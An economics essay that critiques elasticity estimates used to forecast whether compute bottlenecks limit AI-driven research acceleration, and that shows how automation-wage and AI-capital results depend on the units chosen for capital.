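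Before this exchange, Davidson had given two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments limit progress. First, researchers might be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. Second, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments had fallen sharply, but algorithmic progress had not slowed.

The global decline does not show that individual companies could run fewer experiments. As another commenter noted, a company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still devote half of it to 500 experiments at 0.1 percent of full scale. Similarly, if OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, the total was enough for at least 1,000 experiments at 1 percent of the scale of its largest run.

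In an article for Epoch AI, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab gave some direct evidence on extrapolation from small experiments. They reported that the largest past algorithmic advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. This supports counting large experiments, but it describes how people have made discoveries. AI researchers with much more time to analyze each result may need fewer large tests.

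Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson observes that if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same hardware. But if the company uses the gain to train more capable frontier models with the same compute, and needs experiments on a similar scale, E stays the same.

### Alternatives to a CES function

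The commenter who raised the historical objection suggested a production function that treats compute and labor differently. More compute always speeds up research, while more labor multiplies the pace by an amount that levels off and barely depends on how much compute there is. The comment gives no formula, but one that behaves this way is

pace = K^a × 10L/(9 + L),

where K and L are compute and labor relative to today, and a is positive. Cutting labor tenfold makes research 9.1 times slower, and unlimited labor makes it 10 times faster. This reconciles the intuition that a slow company would fall far behind with a fairly low ceiling, and it allows compute to grow by eight orders of magnitude without losing its value.

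Its weakness is that additional labor eventually adds almost nothing, even if compute grows alongside it. Once both have grown 1,000-fold, doubling labor speeds up research by only 0.45 percent. The commenter found this somewhat wild, but Davidson did not, because researchers may reach a point where they can neither design better experiments nor learn anything from smaller ones.

The time needed for sequential steps could also put a ceiling on research speed. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Davidson accepted that experiments that must run in sequence would slow AI research somewhat, but doubted that they would prevent a tenfold speedup. Such a ceiling would remain even if σ were above one.

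A later LessWrong post argues that the CES function leaves out the most important part of the question, which is how today's discoveries make tomorrow's research more productive. It proposes a model of idea production in the style of the economist Charles Jones. Written in terms of software efficiency S, with K and L as compute and labor, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to

S^(−β) × (S^γ K)^a × (S^δ L)^b.

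Here γ and δ measure how much improvements in software raise the effectiveness of compute and researchers, respectively, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With K and L fixed, growth accelerates if aγ + bδ > β.

This function has no ceiling because it multiplies powers of compute and labor, which gives them an elasticity of substitution of one, as in Cobb-Douglas. It therefore rules out Epoch AI's objection by assumption. The post notes that a CES function can replace the product, and that version is more informative. If better software raises effective compute and effective labor equally, with γ = δ = 1, total research input rises in proportion to S whatever σ is, and growth accelerates whenever β is below one. Epoch AI's argument corresponds to γ = 0. Between these cases, when σ is below one and γ is smaller than δ, experiments eventually become the limiting input, and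 growth keeps accelerating only if γ exceeds β. At β = 0.3, each doubling of software efficiency would have to raise the number of useful experiments by more than 23 percent.

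## Estimating compute-labor substitution from AI company data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace these borrowed elasticities with a direct estimate, using data on what four AI companies bought between 2014 and 2024. They estimated that compute and researchers were strong substitutes when they measured the non-labor input as raw compute, but almost perfect complements when they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The complementarity result comes mostly from how they filled a gap in the data.

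### When growth becomes explosive

In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ.

K is research compute, L is research labor, and F is a CES function with elasticity σ and weight γ on compute. The exponent φ is below one if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve, λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work, and θ sets the scale.

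Once AI can replace human researchers, labor becomes L = H + AM/c, where H is the number of human researchers, M is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute each of them needs. Better algorithms then increase labor while K stays fixed. Growth is explosive, in the sense that A heads for infinity in finite time, under these conditions:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
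| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below one, fixed compute caps F, so growth can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. If σ is above one, F eventually grows in proportion to A. With φ = 0.7, λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 1.2 if σ is above one and 0.95 if σ equals one, so an explosion occurs only if σ is above one.

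Because these conditions describe the limit, they make σ = 1 look like a sharper boundary than it is. With equal shares, a 1,000-fold rise in labor raises research effort 23-fold at σ = 0.95 and 42-fold at σ = 1.05. The condition for σ below one is also too strict if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment.

### From budgets to an elasticity

A company that minimizes the cost of its research buys compute and labor until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. For a CES function, this implies

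ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope is σ. At σ = 2.58, a company uses 28 percent more compute per researcher when wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute. Normalization is harmless here, since a change in the units of compute alters only the constant.

The alternative version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = xK/T. T is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x is larger if researchers can learn from smaller experiments. One experiment costs more as T grows, and the equation becomes

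ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant.

Whitfill and Wu estimated both equations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with a separate constant for each company. Their tables report 27 company-years, but the periods they list for the four companies add up to 25. The table below gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
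|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Also allowing for errors in the data about doubles the standard errors of the main estimates, to 0.66 and 0.42. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

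In the data used by both versions, spending on research compute rose relative to payrolls. An operation on a chip became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, so measuring compute in operations implies that companies substituted toward it and σ is above one. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. If compute is measured in these experiments, the same rise in relative spending implies that companies found it hard to replace, and σ is below one.

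### Training compute on both sides

That explanation would be enough if the researchers had observed how much compute each company used for research. They had one figure, a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied the ratio to every company in every year, so K is always T/3. The equation for near-frontier experiments then becomes

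ln T − ln H = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant.

Training compute is now on both sides of the regression. If headcount were unrelated to wages and to training compute, the regression would give a coefficient of exactly one on ln T and a σ of zero. It would also appear to fit very well, because training compute varies far more than headcount does. The actual regression explains 98 percent of the variation.

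Moving ln T from the left side to the right leaves only headcount on the left. This changes the coefficient on ln T by one but does not change the estimate of σ. The estimated σ is therefore the percentage by which headcount falls when relative wages rise one percent and training compute stays the same. The number of experiments cannot respond to anything, because it is x/3 in every year of these data.

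Suppose the true σ is 2, compute and labor have equal shares, and wages rise one percent relative to the price of an experiment. To do the same amount of research, a company runs one percent more experiments and employs one percent fewer researchers. The regression uses only the change in headcount, so it estimates σ as 1. If the company's research also expands by one percent, headcount does not change and the estimate is zero.

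Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot, "the frontier experiments estimate could be badly wrong". They also argue against the raw-compute version on the grounds that, if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ. But they built the left-hand variable from training compute, so adding it would change the estimate of σ whichever version was correct.

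The ratio itself is doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That implies a ratio of nine to one, which is 27 times the ratio used in the regressions. The error doesn't bias the raw-compute estimate if the ratio was off by the same factor every year. But if companies devoted a growing share of their compute to experiments, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show and the raw-compute σ is too low, while if the share fell, σ is too high.

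### Wages, prices and shared trends

Estimating the other variables also involves a lot of guesswork. Headcounts include everyone at the company, so the data overstate growth in the number of researchers if sales and operations staff grew faster. Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind through 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu assume that salaries are 40 percent of total pay. If equity became a larger part of pay as companies competed for researchers, true wages rose faster than the data show, and the raw-compute estimate of σ is too high.

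Even with perfect data, the regression could confuse cause and effect. If better tools let each researcher make good use of more compute, researchers become more valuable, and wages and compute per researcher rise together. The regression would attribute all of this to substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used the local wages of skilled workers as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in AI wages that should not otherwise affect how a company does research. The estimates barely changed. But local wages may rise when AI companies hire aggressively, and the instrument does not correct for training compute appearing on both sides of the regression.

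The regressions also have no year fixed effects, so they rely mainly on trends that all four companies share, namely falling chip prices, rising wages, and growing compute per researcher. Any other trend that made compute more or less useful relative to researchers will distort the estimate of σ, as biased technical change does in national data.

For the table's adjusted compute price, Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, which makes effective compute even cheaper. With this adjustment, the raw-compute estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, although a σ of 0.89 would make compute and labor complements.

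The adjustment appears to be incomplete, because it changes the price of compute but not the quantity. If better algorithms let each operation do more research, the correct equation is

ln(AK/H) = σ ln(Aw/r) + constant.

If all the series followed steady trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 imply that A grew 1.89 times as fast as w/r. The correct equation then gives σ = (2.58 + 1.89)/(1 + 1.89), or about 1.5. This is still above one, but it relies on data from four companies and an assumed rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive".

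### Experiments that could measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. Randomization would make a team's resources independent of everything else that affects its progress. Since this is expensive, they suggest two cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

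The three answers from managers would be enough to place σ above or below one. For example, a commenter on Whitfill and Wu's estimates guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its progress by 1.5, and that doubling its compute would multiply it by 1.18. Doubling both would then multiply progress by 1.77, the product of the two, if σ is one. It would multiply progress by more than that if σ is below one (the inputs are complements), and by less if σ is above one (they are substitutes).

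However, doubling an input is a weak test. The table shows the pace of research after labor increases while compute stays fixed, assuming equal shares and constant returns to scale.

| σ | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

Managers cannot reliably distinguish a 41 percent gain from a 47 percent gain, and measuring a team's progress that precisely would take a very large trial. Increasing labor tenfold or hundredfold would make the three cases easy to tell apart. Companies cannot hire that many people for a trial, but they can run that many AI agents. A trial with agents would also measure the elasticity that forecasts need, which is the one between AI labor and experiments. It would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from the chips that run experiments.

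Randomizing individual researchers' compute budgets would show how much they can discover with little compute. Testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs also work in large ones would help decide whether the right input is raw compute or near-frontier experiments, but only a few companies have enough chips to run that test at the frontier. Team-level trials could understate the elasticity for a whole company, because a company can shift resources toward projects that need less compute, much as customers in Oberfield and Raval's manufacturing data switch between plants.

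### What a speed-up can reveal

Whether AI progress is accelerating on its own today depends on how much a small improvement in AI raises research output now, not directly on σ. That effect is a slope, and σ governs how the slope changes as AI labor becomes abundant. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents and is rising.

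Two months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published evidence that progress had already sped up. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

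If research labor and experimental compute both rise by the same factor above their earlier trends, research effort rises by that factor too, whatever σ is. A speed-up therefore provides information about σ only if the two inputs changed by different factors relative to their trends and both were measured.

Suppose AI added labor while experimental compute stayed on trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth of four- to fivefold in training compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. If the index rises with the logarithm of their product and training compute kept its old growth rate, algorithms would have to improve about 3.1 times as fast to speed up the index 1.9-fold, and 1.9 times as fast to speed it up 1.4-fold. Since a CES function with fixed compute has a ceiling, each of these algorithmic speed-ups implies a minimum σ, which depends on compute's share of research spending.

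| Compute's share | Minimum σ, index 1.4 times as fast | Minimum σ, index 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

On these assumptions, the speed-up would rule out an elasticity of 0.3, the best-practice estimate for capital and labor, and at high compute shares it would rule out any elasticity far below one. The assumption about experimental compute is weak, because METR's finding concerns training compute and Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown enormously. If experimental compute also rose to 3.1 times its trend, the speed-up would no longer imply a minimum elasticity. Part of the speed-up may also have come from better training methods that humans had already developed, since METR thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

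The speed-up is even less informative about how far σ lies above the minimum. With equal shares and experimental compute on trend, making algorithms improve 3.1 times as fast requires a 9.8-fold rise in effective labor if σ = 1 and a 6.1-fold rise if σ = 2.58. Measures of AI's contribution are too crude to distinguish between these cases. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold in one survey and about fourfold at Anthropic, and an eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day. Even if compute and labor were perfect substitutes, effective labor would have to rise 5.3-fold, so if the self-reports are right, something besides labor must have contributed to the speed-up.

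METR had access to better data and found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company withheld most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's finding about bottlenecks is a reason to doubt that experiments already limit Anthropic's research severely, but outsiders cannot use it to estimate σ.

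OpenAI's data on pretraining loss raise the same difficulty. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

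Loss also misses part of what research produces. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A company that moved researchers from reinforcement learning to pretraining could make loss fall faster without doing more research.

The timing of the break may be misleading too. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using compute it already had. If so, the discoveries behind the sudden fall in loss came gradually over those two years, and better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together. The sevenfold change would measure neither the pace of research in 2026 nor the effect of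 adding labor to a fixed stock of compute.

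## Autor and Kausik on falling labor shares and rising wages

A forecaster can represent automation by lowering labor's share parameter. The effect of this change depends on the baseline, even in a Cobb-Douglas function. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, and B.N. Kausik, an independent researcher, use this approach to ask how a falling labor share affects wages. They conclude that labor's share of income is too high to maximize wages in the United States and eleven other rich countries, so further automation would raise average wages in all twelve. But the size and even the sign of the estimated wage effect depend on the units they use for capital.

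### The wage-maximizing labor share

Let λ be labor's share of income, y output per hour of work, and k capital per hour of work. The average hourly wage is then

w = λy.

A lower λ gives workers a smaller fraction of output, but wages can still rise if automation increases output enough. Autor and Kausik consider a family of production functions with constant returns to scale, one for each value of λ. Wages reach a maximum or minimum where

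λ = −1/(∂ ln y/∂λ).

If such a point exists between 0 and 1, and ln y is concave in λ at every such point, there is only one and it is the maximum. They prove that the wage-maximizing share and the maximum wage depend only on k. With constant returns, output per hour depends only on k and λ, so once λ is set to its wage-maximizing value, the wage depends only on k.

The theorem is correct, but it holds for any family of functions. The effect on wages depends on how output changes when λ falls, which the theorem does not specify. For example, if output at a given k were the same for every λ, wages would be proportional to λ and the wage-maximizing labor share would be 100 percent.

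The units also show that a reference amount of capital per hour is missing. A labor share is a pure number, while k is in dollars per hour, so any formula that converts k into a share must compare k with such an amount. In the ordinary CES formula, that amount is one unit.

### Estimates for twelve countries

Autor and Kausik use the ordinary CES function, rewritten in terms of the labor share:

y = A[λ + (1 − λ)k^((1 − σ)/σ)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

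A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. When σ is near one, this is approximately

ln y = ln A + (1 − λ) ln k + ½[(1 − σ)/σ]λ(1 − λ)(ln k)².

They subtract the first two terms on the right from ln y and regress the remainder on λ(1 − λ)(ln k)²/2. The coefficient gives σ. For the United States, data from 1954 to 2019 give a σ of 0.92 (standard error 0.017). For the other countries, pooled data from 1995 to 2020 or 2021 give 0.72 (standard error 0.20).

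They then differentiate the fitted equation with respect to λ. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share, for example from 59.2 to 58.6 percent of income, raises wages by 2.40 percent, with a standard error of 0.04. The estimated effect is positive in every country, smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. Autor and Kausik consider the US figure the most reliable because it is based on the longest record.

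Autor and Kausik also divide past wage growth into the contributions of TFP, capital per hour and the labor share. The US labor share fell by about 0.1 percent a year, which they estimate produced 15.7 percent of wage growth between 1954 and 2019. TFP and capital account for most of the rest. In the other eleven countries, the labor share rose by an average of 0.06 percent a year, which they estimate held wage growth back by 6.1 percent.

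### Dollars and thousands of dollars

Three public figures are enough to check the US result. They come from series that Autor and Kausik used, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes in its database, FRED. The capital stock was $75.6 trillion in 2019, in 2021 dollars (*Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for United States*). Employees worked 257 billion hours that year (*Hours worked by full-time and part-time employees*), so k was $294 and ln k was 5.68. Labor's share of GDP was 59.2 percent (*Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*).

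At a σ of 0.92, the function is close to Cobb-Douglas, which makes the arithmetic simple. Wages are λAk^(1 − λ), the wage-maximizing share is 1/ln k, and a 1 percent fall in the labor share changes wages by

λ ln k − 1 percent.

With the 2019 figures, this is 0.592 × 5.68 − 1, or 2.36 percent, close to the published 2.40 percent. The wage-maximizing labor share is 17.6 percent, compared with 20.5 percent under the exact CES formula with σ at 0.92.

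Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars lowers ln k by 6.9, to −1.23. A 1 percent fall in the labor share then lowers wages by 1.7 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other units.

| Unit for capital per unit of labor | ln k | Wage-maximizing labor share | Effect on wages of a 1% fall in the labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per 2,000-hour work year | 13.28 | 7.5% | +6.9% |
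| Cents per hour | 10.29 | 9.7% | +5.1% |
| Dollars per hour | 5.68 | 17.6% | +2.4% |
| Hundreds of dollars per hour | 1.08 | 93% | −0.4% |
| Thousands of dollars per hour | −1.23 | 100% | −1.7% |

The US economy is the same in every row. Re-estimating σ in the new units would not restore the result. US capital per hour was below $1,000 throughout the sample, so k is below one when measured in thousands of dollars. When k is below one, a lower λ reduces output in the exact CES formula at every value of σ.

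To make countries comparable, Autor and Kausik converted yen, pounds, and Danish and Swedish kronor into euros at average 2015 exchange rates. At 0.00744 euros to the yen, leaving Japan's capital in yen would have added 4.9 to ln k and, with a labor share of 60 percent, 2.9 percentage points to the estimated wage gain from a 1 percent fall in that share. The conversion gives every country the same unit, but that unit is still arbitrary.

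Even the base year for prices affects the estimate. FRED has switched the US capital series from 2017 dollars to 2021 dollars. That change is small, but using the prices of a year when capital goods cost half as much would cut the estimated US wage gain by 0.4 percentage points.

In August, MIT's website still listed *Resolving the automation paradox* as a January 2026 working paper, and no revised version or published comment appears to address the problem of units.

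### Where the production functions cross

Units matter here because Autor and Kausik hold A fixed while they change λ. In the ordinary CES formula, output per hour at k = 1 is A whatever λ is, so all the functions in their family cross at one dollar of capital per hour. From there, functions with a lower labor share rise more steeply, and by $294 they are far above the others. If the unit is a thousand dollars, the functions cross at $1,000 per hour, and today's economy is below the crossing instead of above it.

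The consequences of a large change in λ are hard to believe. If capital is measured in dollars, the Cobb-Douglas version implies that cutting the US labor share from 59.2 to 17.6 percent would multiply output by 10.6 and wages by 3.2, even though capital, hours and TFP stay the same. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the same cut would reduce output by 40 percent.

The normalized function lets the analyst choose the crossing point k₀ openly. In the Cobb-Douglas case it is

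y/y₀ = (k/k₀)^(1 − λ),

and a 1 percent fall in the labor share changes wages by λ ln(k/k₀) − 1 percent. If k₀ is today's capital per hour, the logarithm is zero. Output does not change at first, and wages fall by 1 percent. With this baseline, the long decline in the US labor share would have reduced wage growth by about 6.5 percent instead of contributing 15.7 percent of it.

The lower labor share can still help workers later, because output now responds more to additional capital. For a small change in λ, wages catch up once capital per hour has grown 5.4-fold, which takes about 85 years at 2 percent a year. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also describes wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

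Choosing today's inputs as the baseline is an assumption too. To decide where the functions should cross, an economist needs to know how productive machines are at the tasks they take over.

### How cheap the machines would have to be

Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, uses a task-based model to review research on how automation affects wages and productivity. In this model, output combines many tasks, each done by labor or capital. In the Cobb-Douglas version, labor's income share equals the fraction of tasks that people do.

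Suppose machines take over another 1 percent of all tasks, and let c be the cost of doing one of those tasks with labor divided by the cost of doing it with a machine. The cost of producing a unit of output falls by about ln c percent. With the total amounts of capital and labor fixed, output rises by the same percentage. A 1 percent fall in the labor share therefore changes wages by

λ ln c − 1 percent.

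This matches Autor and Kausik's Cobb-Douglas result, except that c replaces k. The cost ratio c is a pure number, so the units of capital no longer matter. The table uses the US labor share of 59.2 percent.

| Machine's cost as a percentage of labor's cost | Effect on output of a 1% fall in the labor share | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −1.0% |
| 70% | +0.2% | −0.8% |
| 50% | +0.4% | −0.6% |
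| 18.5% | +1.0% | 0 |
| 10% | +1.4% | +0.4% |
| 1% | +2.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.34% | +3.4% | +2.4% |

Average wages rise immediately only if machines do the newly automated tasks for less than about 18 percent of what labor costs. Autor and Kausik's estimate corresponds to the last row, where c is 294, the number of dollars of capital per hour. Holding TFP fixed while λ falls then amounts to assuming that machines cut the cost of these tasks by 99.7 percent. If capital is instead measured in thousands of dollars, it amounts to assuming that machines cost 3.4 times as much as the workers they replace, so no firm would use them.

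Some AI systems may well reach a cost ratio in the hundreds for particular tasks. Autor and Kausik mention "so-so" automation, which displaces workers with little gain in productivity. Their formula cannot represent such automation, because capital per hour determines the cost saving, so the saving is the same for a self-checkout machine as for a system that designs drugs.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) also lowers a labor share while holding productivity fixed, but it keeps the physical units unchanged and explicitly restricts the result to a region where labor is scarce (c above one, in the terms used here). In that region, automation raises output but has an ambiguous effect on wages.

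In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), firms automate a task only if the productivity-adjusted cost of capital is below the wage, and the response of wages depends on that cost. When σ differs from one, labor's share in this model depends on wages and the cost of capital as well as on the fraction of tasks automated, so a change in the share does not directly measure automation.

### Does the historical record support the estimate?

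Autor and Kausik cite the historical fit as evidence for their formula. The contributions of TFP, capital and the labor share add up to within about 1 percent of observed US wage growth, and within about 2 percent for the other countries. One might expect a formula with the wrong effect for the labor share to miss by more.

However, the regression imposes this effect instead of estimating it. Its only free parameters are a constant and the coefficient that determines σ, while (1 − λ) ln k enters with a fixed coefficient of one. Switching to thousands of dollars adds 6.9(1 − λ) to the dependent variable, which the constant cannot absorb because λ changes from year to year. Adding 1 − λ as an explanatory variable would absorb it and allow the point where the functions cross to be estimated from the data.

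Even that regression would have a problem because of how statisticians construct TFP. The US series comes from the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts. In *The Next Generation of the Penn World Table*, Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer calculate TFP growth by dividing output growth by an index of input growth. The index weights labor and capital by their average income shares in the two years being compared. If the inputs stay the same, the index equals one, so TFP grows as much as output.

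Measured TFP includes whatever automation adds to output at given inputs. If measured TFP and inputs are both held fixed, output cannot change when the labor share falls, so wages must fall in proportion. Autor and Kausik's data thus rest on the same assumption as a function normalized at current inputs, which is the opposite of what their formula assumes. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that past TFP growth came largely from improvements in the productivity of capital, and they describe the main benefit of automation as the use of rapidly improving machines. Holding TFP fixed leaves out much of that benefit.

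The close fit over the whole period may come from schooling. The Penn World Table counts a better-educated workforce as a larger labor input, so its TFP excludes education's contribution. Autor and Kausik measure labor only in hours, which leaves growth from education unexplained. In their formula, the falling labor share adds about 0.4 percent a year to US output, and this term may be capturing the growth from education. The two data sources also measure capital differently. TFP in the Penn World Table has used capital services rather than the capital stock since 2019, according to the University of Groningen's *PWT 9.1 has been released* (2019).

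A better test is the period from 2000 to 2012, when the labor share fell quickly, from 63.7 to 59.1 percent. With ln k at about 5.5, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that this drop alone raised output per hour by 29 percent. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States* shows a further 7 percent rise in TFP. Together these imply growth of 38 percent, before counting any increase in capital per hour. US output grew by slightly less than a quarter, and total hours barely changed. Wages, measured as the labor share times output per hour, rose by about 15 percent, while the formula implies at least 28 percent.

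The years since the sample ended look similar. The labor share fell by another 4 percent between 2019 and 2023, which at the published estimate should have raised wages by almost 10 percent. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein (econjared) cites a rise of only 3 percent in real hourly wages since the end of 2019. This comparison is rougher, because hourly wages leave out benefits and the pandemic disrupted both series.

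Part of the decline in the labor share may also have had causes other than automation. Autor and Kausik limit their conclusion to competitive economies, and expect wages to fall if companies use market power to take a larger share of income. But their regression does not distinguish between falls in the labor share with different causes. *Back to the Surplus* (2022) warns that causation can run the other way in such exercises. If workers lose bargaining power and their share of income falls, an economist who fits a production function to the new shares will estimate different parameters, even if firms use the same machines as before.

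## An estimated nested CES model with AI capital

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) presents a recent model from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland that treats AI as a separate kind of capital. It estimates how easily AI substitutes for other inputs in the United States. In the paper's simulations, doubling AI's weight in production lowers long-run output by 1.9 percent, halving the price of AI capital raises it by 1.0 percent, and doing both leaves it almost unchanged. The choice of units appears to make wider use of AI look bad for output here, much as it made automation look good for wages in Autor and Kausik's estimates.

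### Where AI enters the model

Luduvice and Pinheiro build on a model that Krusell, Ohanian, Ríos-Rull and Violante published in 2000, in which cheaper equipment raises the wages of college graduates relative to other workers. They nest the inputs in three steps:

C = [0.676H^η + 0.324E^η]^(1/η)

B = [(1 − w)C^ρ + wM^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y = A S^0.094 [N^φ + B^φ]^(0.864/φ).

High-skill labor H (workers with a college degree) combines with equipment E to form a composite C. AI capital M, with weight w, combines with C to form the high-skill bundle B. B combines with low-skill labor N and structures S, such as offices and factories.

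The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.24 between high-skill labor and equipment, 0.89 between AI capital and the composite (ρ = −0.118), and 2.7 between the high-skill bundle and low-skill labor. The AI weight w is about 2.4 percent. Luduvice and Pinheiro measure each input relative to its average over the sample, so the function is normalized and w is AI's share of the bundle's income at those averages.

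### Measuring AI capital

They tracked the price of AI hardware using Epoch AI's database of AI chips. They regressed the release prices of new chips on computing speed, memory, power use and year, so the year effects measure how the price of a chip of constant quality changed. This price fell 97 percent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 percent a year. The sample includes only 56 chips with prices since 2013.

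They then estimated the stock of AI capital by adding up past investment, adjusting for the falling price and subtracting depreciation of 15.6 percent a year. In 2019 dollars, the stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The investment data are a weak point because they record money flowing into AI companies, including mergers and public offerings, and a merger can transfer billions of dollars without adding any chips.

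This series is too short for the main estimation, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used government data on computers and peripherals instead. The 2.4 percent weight and the elasticity of 0.89 therefore apply to computers in general, including office desktops.

### Doubling the AI weight

A CES function with two inputs shows what determines the sign of the first experiment. Differentiating the formula for the bundle B, with M and C fixed, gives

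∂ ln B/∂w = (M^ρ − C^ρ)/(ρB^ρ).

This expression has the same sign as M − C, whether ρ is positive or negative. Raising AI's weight therefore lowers output exactly when AI capital has a smaller numerical value than the composite. A change of units can reverse the sign of the effect, while the elasticity affects only its size.

Luduvice and Pinheiro write that output falls because "the economy is told to rely on an input it barely holds". They attribute the fall to complementarity, because the composite cannot easily make up for scarce AI capital. But in their robustness checks, output falls slightly more when AI and the composite are substitutes, by 2.04 percent at an elasticity of 1.20 and 2.08 percent at 1.49. The formula shows why output can fall without complementarity.

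Normalization should prevent the problem, because M and C both equal one at the normalization point, so doubling w has no immediate effect. The simulated economy appears to start at this point. The estimated weights imply that AI earns 1.3 percent of income, equipment 16.7 percent and labor 68.4 percent when every input is at its baseline, and the published starting point has exactly these shares.

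The reported fall in output is inconsistent with this starting point. The table compares the published long-run results with those from solving the normalized model with the published parameters, holding labor supply constant. The skill premium, the ratio of high-skill to low-skill wages, starts at 1.819.

| Experiment | Output, published | Output, normalized | Skill premium, published | Skill premium, normalized |
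|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the AI price | +1.00% | +0.95% | 1.849 | 1.850 |
| Double the AI weight | −1.87% | +1.8% | 1.726 | 1.817 |
| Both | −0.01% | +3.6% | 1.781 | 1.875 |

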